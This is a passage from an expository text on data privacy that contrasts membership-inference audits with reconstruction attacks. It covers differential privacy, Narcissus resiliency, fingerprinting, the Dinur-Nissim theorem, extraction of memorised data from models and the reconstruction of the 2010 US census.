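Suppose the hospital has 10,000 distinct records and releases ten of them, chosen at random, complete and unaltered. This release scores well in every membership game described so far, even though nobody would call it private.

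In the ordinary game, the attacker should say "member" if the candidate appears in the release. A member appears with probability 10/10,000, so the true-positive rate is 0.001. If the population is varied enough that a fresh draw never matches an existing record, a non-member never appears, so the false-positive rate is zero and the membership advantage is 0.001. No attack does better, because when the candidate is missing from the release, the ten rows are ten draws from the population and carry no information about the candidate.

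The AUC is also barely above chance. A random member outscores a random non-member if it is one of the ten. Otherwise the two tie, which counts as half a win, so the AUC is 0.001 + 0.999/2 = 0.5005. The TPR at a low FPR doesn't help much either. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack identifies about 0.2% of members, while random guessing identifies 0.1%. An auditor who tests 1,000 of the members will find one of them in the release on average, and has about a 35% chance of finding none.

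The advantage is still 0.001 when the attacker knows more. In the strong game, the attacker knows the other 9,999 records and both candidates for the last one, but the release shows which candidate is in the dataset only if that record is one of the ten. This holds whichever records the attacker knows or chooses. By the formula for two candidates, no attacker can pick the right one more than 50.05% of the time.

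The release even satisfies differential privacy, with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. If two versions of the data differ in one record, the random draw misses that record with probability 0.999, and the two releases are then identical. The probability that the release falls in any given set therefore differs by at most 0.001 between the two versions, as the definition requires. Salem and colleagues note that this guarantee is equivalent to a limit of δ on the distinguishing advantage, so it adds nothing to the membership results.

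*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) examines a similar procedure, which publishes m records drawn at random from n. A release containing Mr Marsh's row has a positive probability if he is in the data and zero probability if he isn't, so the ratio between the two is infinite. No finite ε can bound that ratio, so the procedure can satisfy differential privacy only if δ is greater than zero.

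Dwork and Roth (2014) warn in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that a δ of around 1/n permits a procedure that publishes a few people's complete records. *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning* (2014) shows that a procedure with ε = 0 can release nδ records on average (10 in our example), so δ must be below 1/n. Ponomareva and colleagues give 1/n^1.1 as a typical choice, or about 0.00004 for 10,000 records. Even that would allow a procedure that publishes each record with probability 0.00004, which would expose at least one person in about a third of its runs. The usual methods of adding noise don't fail in this all-or-nothing way, but the value of δ alone does not rule out such a failure.

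### Any record or a particular record

The membership scores and the limit γ ≤ κ + p are correct for this release, and they apply to a record chosen before the hospital makes its random draw. An attacker who wants Mr Marsh's row has only a one in a thousand chance of getting it, but an attacker who will accept any real patients' rows always gets ten.

If each of n people has a probability of at most q of having their record recovered, the expected number of recovered records is at most nq. For 10,000 people and q = 0.001, that limit is ten. To keep it below one, q must be below 0.0001. To guarantee at most a 1% chance that anyone's record is recovered, using only a limit on each person's risk, q must be no more than one in a million.

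Ordinary audits cannot measure anything this small. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and a threshold that flags about half of each group, sampling error alone can move the measured advantage by about 0.04 in either direction. Even an exact measurement might not be very reassuring. The energy-based generator discussed earlier had 9,000 training records and a measured membership advantage of 0.0079. A procedure with that advantage could publish 71 of the records verbatim, although this generator's output contained no exact copies.

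A search for exact copies would also find the hospital's ten records immediately, so it is worth running. But it is a different check from a membership test, and small changes to the records can easily defeat it. If the hospital rounded each patient's age to the nearest five years before publishing the ten rows, the search would miss them, even though they would reveal almost as much.

This is consistent with the common view that reconstruction is a form of membership inference. Ponomareva and colleagues write that a successful reconstruction attack entails a successful membership attack. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, say much the same about every record that a reconstruction algorithm outputs, and add that the converse fails in general. Anyone who reads the hospital's release learns with certainty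 that ten people were patients. But a membership score divides those ten by 10,000, so a low score does not show that the records are safe, because ten exposed patients are just as exposed in a large table as in a small one.

### Averages that hide exposed people

In the ten-record release, everyone has the same small risk until the draw takes place. A release can also have a low score while putting one person at very high risk from the start. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* with a deliberately absurd defence they call "name and shame". It outputs 1 if a particular person is in the data and 0 otherwise. That person has no membership privacy, but everyone else has perfect privacy, so the average advantage over a large dataset is close to zero. The holder could lower the score further just by adding more people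 whom the procedure protects.

The same design also allows reconstruction. Suppose a procedure publishes Mr Marsh's full row whenever he is in the data, and publishes nothing otherwise. Its average membership advantage over 10,000 patients would be about 0.0001, even though anyone could read his record directly from the output.

Real models show a milder form of this. Aerni and colleagues studied image classifiers trained on random halves of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. With one threshold for all images, the membership attack identified 4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. They also used 20,000 trained models to measure the risk to each image separately. At the same FPR, the attack identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images tended to be mislabelled or odd, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

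In an August 2026 *Nature* paper, Knolle and co-workers found a similar pattern in medical AI. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that their attacks were almost perfect for some patients. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, adds that the AUC over all patients could still be near chance, and that the share of vulnerable patients grew with model capacity.

Maricato's own experiments tested membership first and then the recovery of actual content. They used Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the Pile, a public text collection. The membership attack used a model to generate many continuations of a document and compared them with the real text. Adding the attack's strongest score to a classifier that used only the documents, not the model, raised the AUC by 0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.024), so there was no clear sign of a membership signal.

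For the extraction test, Maricato took 500 Pile documents that contained an email address or telephone number, gave the model the text just before it, and sampled 32 continuations. In 83 cases, the largest model produced the exact address or number and did not produce it after unrelated text. The second condition excludes addresses so common that the model would produce them anywhere. The rate was 12.1% in prose and about three times as high in computer code.

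This is good evidence that a weak average membership signal and exact recovery can coexist in one model, but the comparison has limits. The two tests used different sets of documents, and the extraction attacker needed the preceding text. The membership attack could use only sampled text, so an attack that could read the model's probabilities might have done better. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) used much stronger attacks and also found a looser link between membership vulnerability and extraction than earlier work had assumed. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), reliable membership inference is extremely difficult for large language models while extraction is relatively straightforward, although membership is usually assumed to be the easier target.

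### Weak attacks

A low score may also mean only that the auditor used a poor attack. The distance-based tests, for example, missed the "Holland-Netherlands" census record, but shadow modelling found plenty of information in the same releases.

Aerni and colleagues looked for this problem in five defences for image classifiers. One, HAMP, answers each query with random confidence scores, keeping only the order of the labels. Most membership attacks rely on confidence scores, so they perform badly against it. But the scores are only one sign of what the model has memorised, and earlier research had broken similar defences with attacks that used only the predicted label.

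Another of the five defences is closer to sharing a dataset. It trains one model on the private images, uses that model to produce synthetic images, and trains a second model only on those. Researchers had argued that such methods were private partly because the synthetic images did not look like the originals. Aerni and colleagues found no earlier membership test of this type of defence, and they warn that arguments based on appearance can be highly misleading.

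In one study, attacks adapted to each defence and aimed at the records most at risk revealed about ten times as much leakage as earlier evaluations had suggested. Adapting the attacks accounts for only part of that increase, because the earlier evaluations had also averaged leakage over all records. An auditor can easily make both mistakes at once, by using attacks that aren't adapted to the defence and reporting only the average leakage.

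The possible reasons for a low score call for different checks:

| Why the test can pass | Example | A check that would reveal the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reconstruction attacker knows more than the membership attacker | An exact count of 10,000 bits | A strong membership test, with the other records known |
| The score averages over people | A procedure that always publishes Mr Marsh's row | A separate test for each of the most exposed people |
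| The test concerns a record fixed in advance, but the attacker will accept any record | Ten records published at random | A count of the real records that an attacker can recover from the actual release |
| The attack is too weak | A defence that randomises confidence scores | An attack designed for that particular defence |

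## When recovered data counts as reconstruction

Anyone counting the real records that an attacker recovers from a release must first decide which matches qualify as reconstruction. The energy-based generator described earlier produced nine rows that matched real people whose records were not in its training data. Similarly, a large enough table of London patients will probably contain a 34-year-old woman from N4 who stayed two days and did not have hepatitis C, so an attacker who writes down that row will probably match a real patient without looking at the release.

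In *Data Reconstruction*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) doubt that one definition of reconstruction can cover every case. They instead ask what would guarantee that a procedure prevents reconstruction, and what would convincingly show that an attack on a particular release has succeeded.

### The Mona Lisa problem

Suppose a company trains an image generator on a collection in which about half the pictures are copies of the Mona Lisa and the rest are photographs of private citizens. An attacker studies the generator and correctly concludes that the collection contains the Mona Lisa. Anyone could have guessed that, so it is not a breach. If the attacker instead recovers one of the private photographs, the breach is serious.

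Reconstruction robustness compares an attacker's success rate with the baseline κ, the success rate of the best guess made without the release. If recovering any picture counts as success, κ is practically 1 here, because guessing the Mona Lisa always works. An attacker can then do almost no better than the baseline, so even a generator that reproduced citizens' photographs would count as robust.

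One possible repair is to ignore any recovered item that a fresh dataset would contain with probability above some threshold. Cohen and colleagues show that no single threshold works for all kinds of data. If half of all collections include the Mona Lisa, the threshold must be below 1/2 to exclude it. But suppose the data is a string of random bits, and the attacker tries to recover one of them. Any guess at that bit's value fits a fresh string with probability 1/2, so a threshold below 1/2 would exclude every guess, and even a release that published the whole string would pass.

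### Narcissus resiliency

Cohen and colleagues solve this by letting each attacker set its own baseline. They call the resulting guarantee *Narcissus resiliency*, after the figure in Greek myth who became obsessed with his reflection, because the attacker competes against itself. The test runs as follows:

1. The challenger draws a dataset S and makes the release M(S).
2. The attacker sees the release and outputs a reconstruction z.
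3. The challenger checks whether z fits S.
4. The challenger draws a fresh dataset T, from the same source but independently of S, and checks whether the same z fits T.

A rule R defines what fits, with R(S, z) = 1 for a valid reconstruction and 0 otherwise. For example, R might require z to equal some record in S, or to be within a given error of one. The procedure M is Narcissus-resilient if, for every attacker,

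Pr[R(S, z) = 1] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(T, z) = 1] + δ.

To break the guarantee, an attacker must find something that fits the real dataset S much more often than it fits a fresh dataset T. The Mona Lisa doesn't help the attacker because it fits both. A citizen's photograph, however, fits S and almost never fits T. If an attacker can produce such a photograph 30% of the time, and otherwise outputs nothing, the left side is 0.3 and the first term on the right is close to zero, so the guarantee cannot hold with δ much below 0.3. The definition also works for datasets of random bits. An attacker who names ten positions and their values will match a fresh string once in 1,024 attempts on average, and must match the real string noticeably more often than that to break the guarantee.

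This definition correctly classifies the hospital's release of ten of its 10,000 records as allowing reconstruction. An attacker who copies the first published row always matches a record in the original data and, if the population is varied enough, never matches one in a fresh dataset. The gap between the two match rates is 1, whereas the same release had a membership advantage of 0.001.

Membership inference is the same test with a different R. The attacker outputs a rule that labels any record "member" or "non-member". The challenger then draws one record at random from the dataset, and the attacker succeeds if the rule labels it "member". Cohen and colleagues prove that a procedure satisfies this version with ε = 0 exactly when no ordinary membership attacker has an advantage above δ.

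Other choices of R and of the source of datasets turn the inequality into differential privacy, but the guarantee can be weaker. Cohen and colleagues give a procedure for estimating a count that cannot be differentially private because it uses no randomness. It is still Narcissus-resilient under a natural R whenever the records are drawn independently from one population.

An auditor can approximate the fresh dataset with real records that the holder kept out of the release. The memorization gap applies the same idea to synthetic tables. It is the accuracy on people in the data minus the accuracy on people outside it.

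### Judging an attack on one release

Narcissus resiliency describes a procedure run on many possible datasets, but an outside attacker usually has one release and may not know how the data holder made it. Cohen and colleagues call recovering a record from a fixed release *extraction* and propose a separate test for it.

Earlier researchers said a record is extractable if some efficient program can produce it from the release. Taken literally, this makes every record extractable, since the program could just contain the record. Requiring the program to be shorter than the record isn't enough. If the record consists of "34" repeated a thousand times, a very short program can print it without using the release.

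The proposed test therefore compares two programs in the same ordinary programming language, such as Python. One produces the record from the release. The other is the shortest program that produces the record from nothing, and its length is the record's *Kolmogorov complexity*. The quality of the extraction is

1 − (length of the attack program / Kolmogorov complexity of the record).

If a 200-character program recovers a record from the release, and no program shorter than 1,000 characters can produce that record without the release, the quality is 0.8. Values near 1 are strong evidence that the record's content came from the release.

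The extraction test relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute in general. An auditor can run several standard compression programs on the record and check that none shrinks it much, but these programs can miss a hidden pattern. The test also ignores whether the record was secret. The Mona Lisa would take a long program to draw from scratch, so a generator that reproduces it on a short command passes the test even though the picture is public.

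### A release that exposes members and hides their rows

The previous section described releases that resist membership inference but still let attackers reconstruct records. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, a release from which attackers can tell almost perfectly who is in the data but cannot rebuild anyone's row.

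Suppose a table holds n = 1,000 people with d = 64 yes-or-no traits each, and each entry is 1 or 0, set by an independent fair coin toss. The holder groups the traits into 32 pairs and publishes the XOR of each pair, which is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. If a row begins 10 11 00 01, its published version begins 1 0 0 1.

A membership attacker applies the same operation to a candidate's row and looks for the result in the release. Every member's row is there. An outsider's row matches any particular published row with probability 2^(−32), so the false-positive rate is at most

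n × 2^(−d/2) = 1,000 × 2^(−32) ≈ 0.00000023,

or about one in 4.3 million. The membership advantage is above 0.999999.

Now suppose the attacker has no candidate and tries to rebuild a row. A published 1 means that the pair was either 10 or 01, and a published 0 means that it was either 00 or 11. Both options are equally likely, so each published row is consistent with 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) original rows, and each trait is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. However much computing power the attacker has, any guess gets 32 of the 64 traits right on average, the same as a guess made without the release. The chance of getting at least three quarters of the traits (48) right for a given person is at most about 0.35%, and it shrinks quickly as the number of traits grows.

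The release can still cause harm because it discloses 32 bits of true information about each person. Kaplan and colleagues leave open whether to call that memorisation. If one pair recorded HIV and hepatitis C status, a published 1 would show that the person had exactly one of the two infections. The example also depends on the fair coins. If each trait were present in only 1% of people, a published 1 would raise the chance that the person had the first trait in the pair from 1% to 50%. The attacker's best guess at a complete row would be exactly right 72% of the time, compared with 53% without the release.

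### What the attacker already knew

The protection also fails if the attacker has enough side information. Suppose the attacker has a list of a million people's complete rows and knows that the 1,000 people in the table are among them. The attacker converts each row on the list and keeps those that match the release. This recovers all 1,000 original rows, with an average of 0.23 false matches.

It is debatable whether the attacker reconstructed those rows, since they were all already on the list. Kaplan and colleagues point out that someone who already knows a row is in the data gains nothing by "recovering" it. They also ask what to conclude if the attacker was 99% or 10% sure beforehand.

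Narcissus resiliency doesn't settle this question. Its inequality must hold for every attacker, including one built with full knowledge of the population. The XOR release therefore fails if the population is a particular million people, because an attacker could have the list of them. It passes if every possible row is equally likely, because then there is no useful list.

Kaplan and colleagues therefore model the attacker's ignorance explicitly, in a definition they call *Bayesian extraction safety*. The population is drawn at random from a family of possible populations, and the attacker knows the family but not which population the data came from. The inequality has the same form as before, with S and T drawn from the same population and both probabilities averaged over the family.

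A fuller version allows the attacker any side information K and measures how much K gave away. It uses *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability. With logarithms to base 2, a row of 64 fair coin tosses has a surprisal of 64 bits. For the attacker with a list of a million rows, the surprisal of each row is about 20 bits, since 2^20 is about a million. A recovered row z counts only if

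surprisal of z given K and the other rows ≥ ξ × surprisal of z given the other rows alone,

where ξ (xi) is a fraction chosen in advance. The attacker must also do better than the same output would do on a fresh dataset consistent with K.

With the list, the ratio is 20/64, or 0.31, so the attacker has reconstructed 1,000 people's rows if ξ is 0.1 but nothing if ξ is 0.5. Kaplan and colleagues call their exact choice of comparison somewhat arbitrary and mention several alternatives.

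This matters for the informed attackers discussed earlier. In strong membership inference, the two candidates for Mr Marsh's row may differ only in his hepatitis C status, so the remaining surprisal is one bit. For a long row, the definition would exclude this attack at any ordinary value of ξ, even though that bit is probably what Mr Marsh most wants to keep private. The definition is reasonable for reconstruction of whole rows, but a data holder could not use it to claim that a release is private. Kaplan and colleagues stress that it offers less than differential privacy.

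### Fingerprinting attacks

Kaplan and colleagues developed the definition partly to reinterpret a well-known family of results involving *fingerprinting codes*. These codes began as a way to trace leaked digital content. A distributor hides a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy, so the marks in a leaked copy identify its source.

Privacy researchers apply the same mathematics to published averages. Suppose a table has n people and d yes-or-no traits, and the holder publishes the share of people with each trait. Each member's row pulls every average slightly towards its own values, so it resembles the averages a little more than an outsider's row does. With enough traits, these small differences add up and reveal who is a member. Mark Bun, Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan used this to prove that no differentially private procedure can publish usefully accurate averages unless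 n is greater than roughly √d. For 100 million traits, that means about 10,000 people.

Kaplan and colleagues argue that these are membership attacks, not reconstruction. They study the standard hard case, due to Gábor Tardos, in which each trait has its own frequency, drawn at random between 0 and 1. They show that an attacker with no side information has only a small probability of rebuilding any row with at most 4% of its entries wrong, even if the holder publishes the exact averages.

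The result holds because an average reveals how many people have a trait but not which people, and in this model every arrangement within a column is equally likely. With high probability, at least a fifth of the traits are held by between a quarter and three quarters of the people. The attacker's row will almost certainly be wrong on at least a fifth of those traits, which is at least 1/25 of the whole row. The result applies only to whole rows, so a single trait can still be revealed. If every person in the table had hepatitis C, for example, the published average would be 1 and would reveal everyone's diagnosis.

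Exact averages can allow reconstruction when an attacker has side information. Someone who knows every row but one can subtract the known rows from the totals, as with the exact count of blood-pressure bits, and recover the last person's entire row.

Adding noise to each average prevents this. The noise only has to make each average differentially private on its own, with some small constant ε̂. Across all d traits, the guarantee adds up to ε̂d. For ε̂ = 0.1 and 100 million traits, this is ten million, which is far too large to be a meaningful differential privacy guarantee but still enough to prevent reconstruction of rows the attacker knew little about. Including a person's row can multiply any attack's chance of success by at most e^(ε̂d), or about 2^(0.14d) for ε̂ = 0.1. If the attacker was missing d/2 bits of the row, the chance of guessing it without that person's data was at most 2^(−0.5d).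 With the release, the chance is at most about 2^(−0.36d) for each row, which is negligible when d is large.

The noisy averages can still reveal membership. An attacker who has two rows, one from the data and one from outside it, can usually tell which one is in the data. Kaplan and colleagues do not count this as reconstruction because the attacker already had both rows. On their account, a data holder who only needs to prevent reconstruction can publish useful averages from far fewer people than differential privacy would require.

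### Turning a membership test into a reconstruction

A membership test needs a candidate record, so an attacker who wants to use one to reconstruct data has to find candidates first. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, describe membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem. They knew of no attempt to use membership inference for reconstruction, and for images they considered it impractical because the attacker would have to try every combination of pixels.

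Salem and colleagues prove that the conversion always works in principle. In their Theorem 5, the attacker picks one possible record uniformly at random, runs the membership test on it, and outputs it if the test says "member". If m is the number of possible records, this gives

reconstruction advantage = membership advantage / m.

For a one-bit record, m is 2, and a perfect membership test gives a reconstruction advantage of 0.5. For a row of 64 bits, m is about 1.8 × 10^19, and a perfect test gives an advantage of about 5 × 10^(−20). The theorem is therefore almost useless for records of any substantial size. To use it to prove that the membership advantage for a 64-bit row was below 0.01, a holder would first have to prove that no reconstruction attacker had an advantage above about 5 × 10^(−22).

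The attacker in that proof tests only one candidate. Testing all 2^64 possible rows would not help against the XOR release. Even with the test's tiny false-positive rate, about 4.3 trillion rows would pass, and only 1,000 of them would be real.

Levi and Dagan make the search feasible by letting the attacker design the population. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker designs a family of populations. The challenger draws one and tells the attacker which it is.
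2. The attacker draws N = n²/δ candidate records from it. This list becomes the new population, with every candidate equally likely.
3. The challenger draws n records from the list and gives them to the holder, who makes the release without seeing the list.
4. The attacker runs the membership test on every candidate and outputs all those that pass.

Here δ is the failure probability that the attacker will tolerate. With n = 100 and δ = 0.01, the list has 10,000/0.01 = 1,000,000 candidates, which is long enough that 100 random draws have only about a 0.5% chance of including a repeat. The theorem requires a false-positive rate of about δ²/n², which is 0.0001/10,000 = 10^(−8). A million tests at that rate produce an average of 0.01 false alarms, so there is about a 99% chance that everything the attacker outputs is a real record. If the test detects half of all members, the attacker recovers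 about 50 of the 100 records.

The low false-positive rate is essential. At 0.1%, a rate auditors often use, the same attack would produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside the 50 real records, and the attacker couldn't tell which records were real.

### Why the two results are compatible

The same XOR release can be safe in one game and fail in the other. In Levi and Dagan's game with 100 people and 64 traits, the false-positive rate is at most 100 × 2^(−32), or about 2.3 × 10^(−8). The attacker would recover every row, with about a 2% chance of including any false ones. In Kaplan and colleagues' example, nobody can rebuild even one row.

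How much the attacker has to find out depends on whether they already have a list of candidates. With a list of a million candidates, the attacker needs about 20 bits to determine each row, so the 32 bits that the holder publishes about each person are enough. Without a list, the attacker needs 64 bits, so the 32 published bits leave half of the information unknown.

Levi and Dagan also prove a result for an attacker who has no list of complete records, and this one is harder to reconcile with the fingerprinting result. It concerns procedures that accurately estimate an average for every possible population from about as few records as the task allows. Idan Attias and co-workers had shown that any such procedure must reveal membership for some population. Levi and Dagan show that, for some population, any such procedure must also reveal a constant fraction of its records, complete and exact.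 Kaplan and colleagues, however, say that the hard case behind the Attias result has a solution that prevents extraction.

The two proofs use different data. In Tardos's hard case, the traits vary independently once their frequencies are set, so the number of unknown bits in a row grows in proportion to d. Levi and Dagan's rows also have d entries, but they are highly repetitive. Each record belongs to one of n²/δ categories. Within a category, a few entries are fixed and the rest form about d^(1/4) blocks, where all entries within a block have the same value. The attacker knows which entries belong to each block. The release may contain too little signal about a single entry to determine its value, but the attacker can add up the signal across a block to determine the value its entries share. The attacker builds one candidate record per category this way, then runs the membership test on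 each.

With n = 100, Levi and Dagan's proof needs d to be at least on the order of 10^16, which they acknowledge is large in practice. A row with 10^16 entries would have only about 10,000 unknown bits, apart from its category. Noise that protects a row with 10^16 independent entries gives no assurance for one with 10,000 unknown bits, because the factor e^(ε̂d) in Kaplan and colleagues' proof is then vastly larger than the number of possible rows. Real data is often repetitive too, but rarely on this scale.

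Their theorem also doesn't imply that any particular release is vulnerable. The choice of population depends on the procedure, and Levi and Dagan prove that some such dependence is unavoidable at the usual sample size. If the population were known in advance, the holder could prepare an answer for it, check that the sample average was close to the population average, and then publish the prepared answer. That answer would be accurate and would reveal only that the records had passed the check. For the attack on repetitive data, however, the attacker doesn't need to know the exact population, and a moderate number of fresh samples is enough.

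Whether a membership test can recover real records therefore depends largely on how many candidates the attacker must consider. Our hospital's table might allow 100 ages, two sexes, 20 postcode districts, 30 lengths of stay and two hepatitis C results, which makes 240,000 possible rows. An attacker could test all of them, which would be impossible with all possible photographs. A test that found 4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 40 of the 1,000 patients' rows and about 240 rows that match no patient. For nearly all the flagged rows to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to be around one in a million, which is too low for an ordinary audit to measure.

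## Solving for records from accurate statistics

Sometimes everyone already knows who is in the data. Suppose a clinic tests four colleagues, A, B, C and D, for an infection. Anyone in their office knows that A and B are women, C and D are men, and only A and C are over 60. The clinic publishes three counts: one woman is ill, two people over 60 are ill, and two people are ill in total.

Write a = 1 if A is ill and a = 0 if not, and likewise for the others. The counts become three equations:

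a + b = 1

a + c = 2

a + b + c + d = 2

Since a + c = 2, A and C must both be ill. Then a + b = 1 means B is well, and the total of two means D is well too. The release has reduced the 16 possible combinations of diagnoses to one.

An ordinary membership test would test whether A was among the people tested for the infection. A's participation was never secret, so the result has no bearing on A's diagnosis. A strong membership test could expose the problem, because its two candidate records could be A's with the infection and A's without it. The most important real case is a national census, where membership reveals almost nothing because nearly everyone is in the data.

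### How much noise prevents it

The clinic could protect its patients by publishing counts that are slightly wrong. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how wrong the counts need to be. In their model, each of n people has one secret bit, such as ill or well. The attacker knows who the people are and can ask how many members of any group are ill. The data holder's answers can be off by up to E.

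Suppose every answer is within E of the true count. An attacker with unlimited computing power can ask how many people are ill in every possible group, then pick any list of diagnoses that fits all the answers to within E. This list is wrong about at most 4E people. The people it wrongly marks as ill form one of the groups, and the true count for that group is zero, so the holder's answer was at most E. The list fits that answer to within E, so it marks at most 2E people in the group as ill. Since it marks everyone in the group as ill, the group has at most 2E members. The same reasoning gives a limit of 2E for people wrongly marked as healthy. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, the attacker gets at least 96% of the diagnoses right.

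Nobody could ask about every possible group drawn from 10,000 people. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that, for a dataset of n people, somewhat more than n randomly chosen groups are enough if the errors are well below √n, which is 100 in this example. The attacker can find nearly all the diagnoses with linear programming, a standard, fast method. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 people. Its count for a random group will typically differ from the true count by about 16 or more, so answers accurate to within one or two would rule the list out, but errors of around 100 would hide the difference.

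*An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) calls this the database reconstruction theorem, and uses the term "blatantly non-private" for methods open to such attacks. An error of √n is tolerable in a large group, since in a group of 10,000 it is 100 people, or one percentage point. But in a neighbourhood of 16 people, an error of four would make most counts useless, and statistical offices publish many counts for areas that small.

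### The 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 count of 308,745,538 people. Many described a single census block, which can have just one resident. The bureau was much more careful with individual records, releasing only a 10% sample and giving no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested whether the individual records could be reconstructed from the published tables.

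They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to solve for each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For the smallest blocks, anyone can do this by hand. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. The tables show one white person in the block, one white man aged 25 to 29, and nobody Hispanic, which gives the whole record. For larger blocks, the researchers treated each published count as an equation, as in the clinic example, and used commercial software to find a set of records that satisfied all of them.

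Several sets of records might fit the same tables, so the researchers also calculated how much any two solutions could differ. With age grouped into 38 bands, the solutions could not differ at all in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker can do this calculation with public tables alone, and so would know which reconstructed records are certain to be right. Across the country, at most 20.1% of records could differ from the confidential file. Removing two of the 34 tables reduced the number of certain records by 14.3 million.

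The bureau had swapped some households between locations before producing the tables, so the file behind them differed slightly from the original census returns. Even so, the reconstruction agreed with the unswapped records for 91.8% of the population, according to *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023).

Abowd and colleagues then tried to attach names to the reconstructed records by matching them to commercial databases on block, sex and age. The reconstructed race and ethnicity were correct for 41.2% of matches, while guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each block was correct for 45.9%. When the attacker had everyone's accurate address, sex and age, the attack was correct for 77.9% of matches and guessing for 76.6%.

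These averages seem to support critics such as Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, who had argued that the reconstruction was no better than chance. Abowd and colleagues reply that the averages mostly describe people who resemble their neighbours, whose race anyone could guess even if those people had never filled in a form. The tables put people who differ from their neighbours at risk. In one Alabama block with a single solution, 12 residents were Black and four were white. One of the white residents was the block's only man aged 67 to 69. A guess based on the majority would get his race wrong, but anyone who knew his age and address could read it from the reconstruction. Nationally, 3.4 million people in blocks with a single solution had a unique combination of sex and age band and differed from the majority in race or ethnicity, so guessing the majority would always be wrong for them.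 The attack was right for 95% of them.

### The dispute over uniqueness and identity

Another critique, *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022), argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables for any census tract (an area made up of many blocks), and that they assign identities differently. It concludes that without a unique solution, re-identification amounts to random matching.

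The number of solutions is a poor guide to the risk, though, because a huge number can differ only in trivial ways. For example, the block tables might show that a woman is between 40 and 44 without giving her exact age. With 50 such women, an enormous number of solutions could agree on everyone's sex, age band, race and ethnicity. The bureau's calculation of how far solutions can differ therefore answers this objection well for the 97 million people whose records are certain. For the other two-thirds of the population, the attacker knows only an upper limit on the number of errors.

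Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, warned against using the quality of a reconstruction to measure the risk of re-identification. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) likewise treats reconstruction and re-identification as two steps with separate success rates. The commercial databases support this distinction, since only 37% of their records agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age band. But the attack on minority residents includes the matching step, so the distinction is not a reason to dismiss that result.

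Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also argued that traditional methods, properly used, can prevent reconstruction, and that the size of the area for which exact counts are published matters more than the method. The bureau's results are consistent with the point about area, since the one-person block was easy to reconstruct. Simson Garfinkel, a co-author of the census attack, replied that traditional methods were not an option for the 2020 census, for which the bureau adopted differential privacy. In a rejoinder, Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer stood by their arguments.

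### When several solutions fit

An attacker who can't find a unique solution can look for what the solutions have in common. If the clinic had published only that two people over 60 were ill and that three people were ill in all, the third could be B or D, but A and C would be ill in both solutions.

Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, applied this idea to the census. Their program starts with random records and adjusts them until their counts are close to the published ones. They ran it 100 times and ranked the records by how often they appeared. This ranking would put the records most likely to be real at the top if each run were a random draw from all the datasets that fit the counts, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand. Dick and colleagues have no proof that their program works this way, but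 in their tests the highest-ranked records were more often real.

Since the real census records are confidential, they tested the attack on artificial records that the bureau had released, treating these as the true records. They chose one tract at random from each state. When the attack did not have to recover which block each person lived in, more than 90% of its top-ranked records matched true records, even in a list half as long as the number of distinct true records.

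To find out how much of the attack's success came from the published counts, the researchers split each tract's records in half, attacked one half and used the other half as guesses. This unrealistically strong baseline beat the attack when the attack started from random records, but the attack did clearly better when it started from those same guesses. The counts must therefore have added information about those particular residents. Guesses based on the county, state or whole country did worse than the attack even when it started from random records.

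The attacker gets a ranking but no reliable estimate of how likely each record is to be real. *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* (2023) reports experiments in which an attacker could not use the ranking to re-identify people or infer unknown attributes. A record may rank high only because it is of a common type, and it would then reveal little about any one resident. Dick and colleagues showed that the attack finds real records, but not that it harms identifiable people.

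Mao and colleagues instead targeted particular people, using only one published count for every four residents. The attacker knows the target's age, sex and race, and that nobody else in the data shares all three. The attack finds a solution to the equations, then searches for another that gives the target a different ethnicity. If there is none, the ethnicity is certain. Otherwise, a classifier trained on simulated tables guesses it. This attack reached an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the best attack that tried to reconstruct the whole dataset.

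The same experiments show how a membership audit can miss this kind of risk. The bureau's equation-solving attack had an AUC of 0.63 for inferring ethnicity, but was no better than chance when Mao and colleagues adapted it to infer membership. Their own membership attack reached an AUC of 0.85, so membership could be inferred from the counts, but only with a suitable attack.

### From synthetic records back to counts

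Even if a synthetic table is released without statistics, anyone who has it can count the rows that match particular values. Analysts want these counts to be close to those in the real data, so a good generator preserves them. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher, 2023) uses the counts to attack synthetic tables without needing any copied rows.

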